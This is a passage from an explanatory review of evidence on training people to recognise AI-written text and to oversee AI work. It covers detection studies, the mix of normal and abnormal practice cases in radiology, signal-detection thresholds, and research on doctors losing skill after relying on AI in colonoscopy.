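Clark and colleagues then gave another 1,170 people one of three short trainings before the GPT-3 task. One group read instructions about which features were useful clues and which were misleading. Another practised on three passages and saw the correct answer and an explanation after each. A third did the same with pairs of passages that began from the same prompt, one written by a person and the other by a machine. The table averages the results over the three kinds of text, and its false alarm rates are calculated from the published figures.

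| Training | Accuracy | AI texts recognized | Human texts mistaken for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 36% | 35% |
| Instructions | 52% | 39% | 35% |
| Three examples | 55% | 50% | 39% |
| Three pairs | 53% | 50% | 45% |

Only the group trained with single examples did significantly better than untrained people, and its gain was not significant for any one kind of text. Much of the change was in how readily people called a text human. Untrained people had called about two-thirds of the texts human, and seeing what GPT-3 could do made people more suspicious. In the group trained with pairs, the hit rate rose by 14 percentage points, but the false alarm rate also rose by 10.

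### Practice with feedback

Three examples may be too few. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) gave 254 Czech speakers 20 pairs of passages, including three pairs that served only as attention checks. In each pair, one passage came from a human-written text and the other was GPT-4o's continuation of the same text. Half of the participants, chosen at random, learned after each pair whether they had been right, but they were not told what to look for.

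The group with feedback was right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the group without it. Only the feedback group improved, with the odds of a correct answer rising by about 5% per pair. At that rate, someone who started at 55% would reach about 77% by the twentieth pair, although the actual results fluctuated a lot.

Feedback also corrected misplaced confidence. Without feedback, people made the most mistakes when they felt most certain, and they were right less than half the time at the highest level of confidence. They tended to assume that the passage they found easier to read was the human one. Their odds of being right were about eight times as high when that assumption held as when it didn't. The ratio was about three and a half in the feedback group, so they relied on the assumption less.

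Because participants were assigned at random, the feedback almost certainly caused the difference. However, all the machine-written passages came from GPT-4o, so people may have learned the habits of that model in particular. The experiment also ended with the last pair, so it doesn't show whether people still remembered those habits a week later.

### Long exposure

People with no training did much better. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired freelancers to read articles of up to 1,000 words and explain in a paragraph why they thought a person or a model had written each one. Half of the articles came from American newspapers and magazines, and a model wrote the other half from the same headlines.

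On the first 60 articles, four people who never used language models, or never used them for writing, recognized 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 52% of the human ones as AI. Five people who often used the models for writing and editing recognized 93% and wrongly flagged about 4%. Across 300 articles, including some that the researchers had disguised to avoid detection, the majority vote of these five was wrong once.

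The table compares d′, a measure of how well people separated the two kinds of text, calculated from the published rates. (For pairs, d′ is √2 × z(share correct).) The table includes 63 university lecturers, who recognized 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human ones. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of studies on recognizing AI-generated content, reports their results.

| People | d′ |
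|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, untrained | 0.0 |
| Clark and colleagues, three examples | 0.3 |
| Milička and colleagues, no feedback | 0.2 |
| Milička and colleagues, feedback | 0.5 |
| University lecturers | 0.5 |
| Russell and colleagues, no AI use for writing | 0.1 |
| Russell and colleagues, frequent AI use for writing | 3.2 |

Longer texts and better pay can't explain the last figure, because people who didn't write with AI read the same articles on the same terms and scored close to chance. They were also nearly as confident, rating their confidence 4.0 out of 5, compared with 4.4. The lecturers' result suggests that knowing how people write in a field isn't enough either.

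It is less clear that exposure made the difference. Russell and colleagues began with five people, one of whom was nearly perfect, and hired four more with backgrounds like that person's. If background had nothing to do with skill, there would be a 1 in 70 chance that all four newcomers would outperform all four weak readers from the first group, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But people who edit and write for a living probably read more closely than others, and they may have been good at this before they ever used a language model.

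Milička and colleagues found that how often people used AI did not predict their accuracy, with or without feedback. This is limited evidence against exposure, because they asked about any use of AI, and someone who has an AI explain chemistry every day may never look closely at its prose. Two of the groups that Russell and colleagues compared differed in whether they used AI for writing specifically. A better study would recruit people who don't write with AI, ask a random half of them to do so for three months, and then test everyone.

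The frequent users' explanations show that they had learned which particular words the models overused, while the other readers suspected any unusual word. The frequent users had also learned habits of human writing that most readers wouldn't notice, such as journalists repeating "says" where a model varies the verb.

Such knowledge can be hard to pass on in writing. Russell and colleagues compiled the explanations into a guide and gave it to GPT-4o. The guide raised GPT-4o's hit rate on articles by a newer model, o1-Pro, from 57% to 80%, and its false alarm rate from 3% to 7%. But on disguised o1-Pro articles, the guide lowered the hit rate from 7% to 3%. People might use the guide better, but nobody tested that.

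### When the AI changes

Knowledge gained from one model can also become outdated. One of the five frequent users recognized 87% of GPT-4o's articles as AI-written but only 17% of o1-Pro's, because they relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author. Another, who looked mainly for words that ChatGPT overuses, wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the batch that included articles by Claude. The majority vote hid both problems because the other readers made different mistakes, but an overseer who works alone doesn't have other readers to correct them.

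Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with models from 2026. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports that 1,054 people could not tell AI-written news from human news, but the newest model tested was GPT-4o. About 98% of the texts were AI-written, so fewer than 50 of the 2,318 judgments were of human texts. The published numbers are also not quite consistent, since 1,054 people who each rated at least five texts would have made more than 5,000 judgments.

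Loth and colleagues observed that accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 texts and fell after about 30, when people increasingly called everything fake. If that pattern is real, training sessions should be short, and a test at the end of a long one would understate what people had learned.

In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), two raters looked for AI-written answers to a survey, and other checks also flagged 80% of the participants the raters suspected. The paper attributes the raters' success mostly to people not trying to hide their use of AI. Human readers may soon matter less for this task, because leading models can identify the source from a single text, according to *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026).

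### How many normal cases to show

Trainers have to decide how many practice cases should be bad. Doctors who read medical images have long faced this question, because serious findings are rare. In breast screening, fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer, according to *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists*, so a trainee could read 100 screening cases without seeing a cancer.

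Courses therefore add abnormal cases. In *Improvement of radiographer commenting accuracy of the appendicular skeleton*, 75% of the cases in a pilot course on reading limb X-rays were abnormal. Boutis, Cano and colleagues (2016), in *Interpretation difficulty of normal versus abnormal radiographs using a pediatric example*, point out that teaching collections usually contain mostly abnormal images, which implies that normal ones are easy to read. One of the Australian radiologists objected that courses don't normally teach people to read normal cases, which is a large part of the job.

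In a randomized trial published in 2012, Martin Pusic and colleagues had junior doctors practise on X-rays of children's ankles, with a different share of abnormal images in each group. The groups ended up about equally accurate overall. But doctors who had practised on mostly abnormal images found more of the abnormalities and raised more false alarms.

Signal detection theory predicts this. If b is the share of bad cases, someone who wants to be right as often as possible should set the threshold at

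c = ln[(1 − b) / b] / d′

When most cases are bad, c is negative, meaning the learner should flag a case on slight evidence. Suppose three people with the same skill (a d′ of 2) each learn the best threshold for a different practice set. They then keep those thresholds when they start work on real cases, of which 1% are bad.

| Bad cases in practice | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Bad cases flagged (of 10) | Good cases flagged (of 990) |
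|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 94% | 33% | 9 | 323 |
| 50% | 84% | 16% | 8 | 157 |
| 25% | 67% | 6% | 7 | 60 |

The person trained on mostly bad cases flags 323 good ones to catch 9 bad ones. Feedback on the job might correct this, but someone who never learns which flags were false alarms has little reason to change.

Practising on a realistic mix doesn't solve the problem. With 1% of cases bad, the formula gives a threshold c of about 2.3. A learner using it would flag only one bad case in ten and still have excellent overall accuracy. A trainer who cares more about missed cases than about false alarms has to say so and choose a practice mix or scoring rule that rewards catching bad cases.

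The mix also limits how much of the normal range a learner sees. The course on limb X-rays had 60 practice cases, so about 15 of them were normal. If a harmless variation occurs in one normal case in 50, the chance of meeting it at least once among 15 is

1 − 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 26%

With 150 normal cases, the chance rises to 95%. A learner who has never seen the variation may well mistake it for a fault. Similarly, code reviewers who train on famous security flaws would learn to recognize those flaws, but might object to sound code that solves a problem in an unusual way.

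### Whether reliance on AI weakens a baseline

People who have acquired a baseline may lose it if an AI takes over the work that maintained it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system for spotting growths, which they then used on some days but not others.

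Doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The difference of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and adjusting for patients' age and sex didn't remove it.

But patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, so something else may have changed. Workload is the most serious possibility. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. These may have been different kinds of patients, and busier doctors may have searched less carefully. Rates also fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, which could happen by chance if those early results were unusually good. *Augmentation or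 erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when the AI was on, which is also below the original 28.4%, though the difference isn't statistically significant. This doesn't establish that doctors lost skill, because the figures would look the same if a heavier workload had lowered every doctor's rate and the AI had recovered part of the loss.

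In an exchange of letters under the same title (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), Budzyń and two co-authors said their study generated a hypothesis rather than a definite answer. A Norwegian trial has since tested a related hypothesis. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors across 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

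| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. This is reassuring but doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The inexperienced doctors were gaining ordinary practice throughout the trial, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

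The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors worked without AI only on some days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once the AI is gone. That would fit a lapse of attention better than lost knowledge. Someone who expects a machine to point out growths may look around less but still recognize them just as easily. Budzyń and colleagues likewise suspect that the doctors became less focused and less motivated.

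Other evidence is mixed. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, describes a three-year study at a single centre in which results without AI did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The research team included developers of the AI system. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had used AI in their initial training did better in later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors. But *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports evidence of lost skills among software engineers as well as physicians. This matters for oversight because engineers who stop writing code are often the ones who have to check AI-written code.

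In their letter, van de Sande and colleagues propose regular periods of work with the AI switched off, and separate records of how people perform with and without it. The records are worth keeping even if the Polish result turns out to be wrong, because an organization that measures only the combined performance of people and AI can't tell whether the people are getting worse.

### Which means of teaching have the best evidence

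Practice with immediate feedback has the strongest support. In a randomized experiment on recognizing AI-written text, it raised accuracy and corrected false confidence. The closest evidence from oversight itself comes from Bowman and colleagues. Their participants also got feedback after every question, but the study had no comparison group without feedback.

A few explained examples come next, with a small gain in a large experiment. Written instructions follow, with an effect too small to distinguish from chance. Long exposure is hard to rank. The people who had it performed by far the best, but there were only five of them, and no experiment has tested whether the exposure itself helps or whether the kind of person who seeks it performs better anyway. A randomized trial supports the effect of changing the mix of normal and abnormal cases, but the trial was in radiology, not in work with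 AI.

None of these methods has been properly tested on the task that matters most, finding mistakes in an AI's work. A fairly simple test would have people judge 100 of an AI's answers in a field they don't know. After each answer, a random half of the people would learn whether it was right. Everyone would then judge new answers from the same model and its successor, without feedback. Hit rates and false alarm rates would show whether the training had improved people's judgment or only made them more suspicious, and repeating the test a month later would show how much of any improvement lasted.

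Both the test and the training would need answers that somebody has already checked. Trainers can give feedback only on questions they can settle, so people would practise on easier work than they will have to oversee. They might learn that a model's mistakes come with vague reasoning or missing steps, and then meet harder problems where the reasoning behind the mistakes is fluent and complete. Trainers could reduce this risk by including some old problems that were too hard to check when the AI first answered them but have since been resolved by experts.
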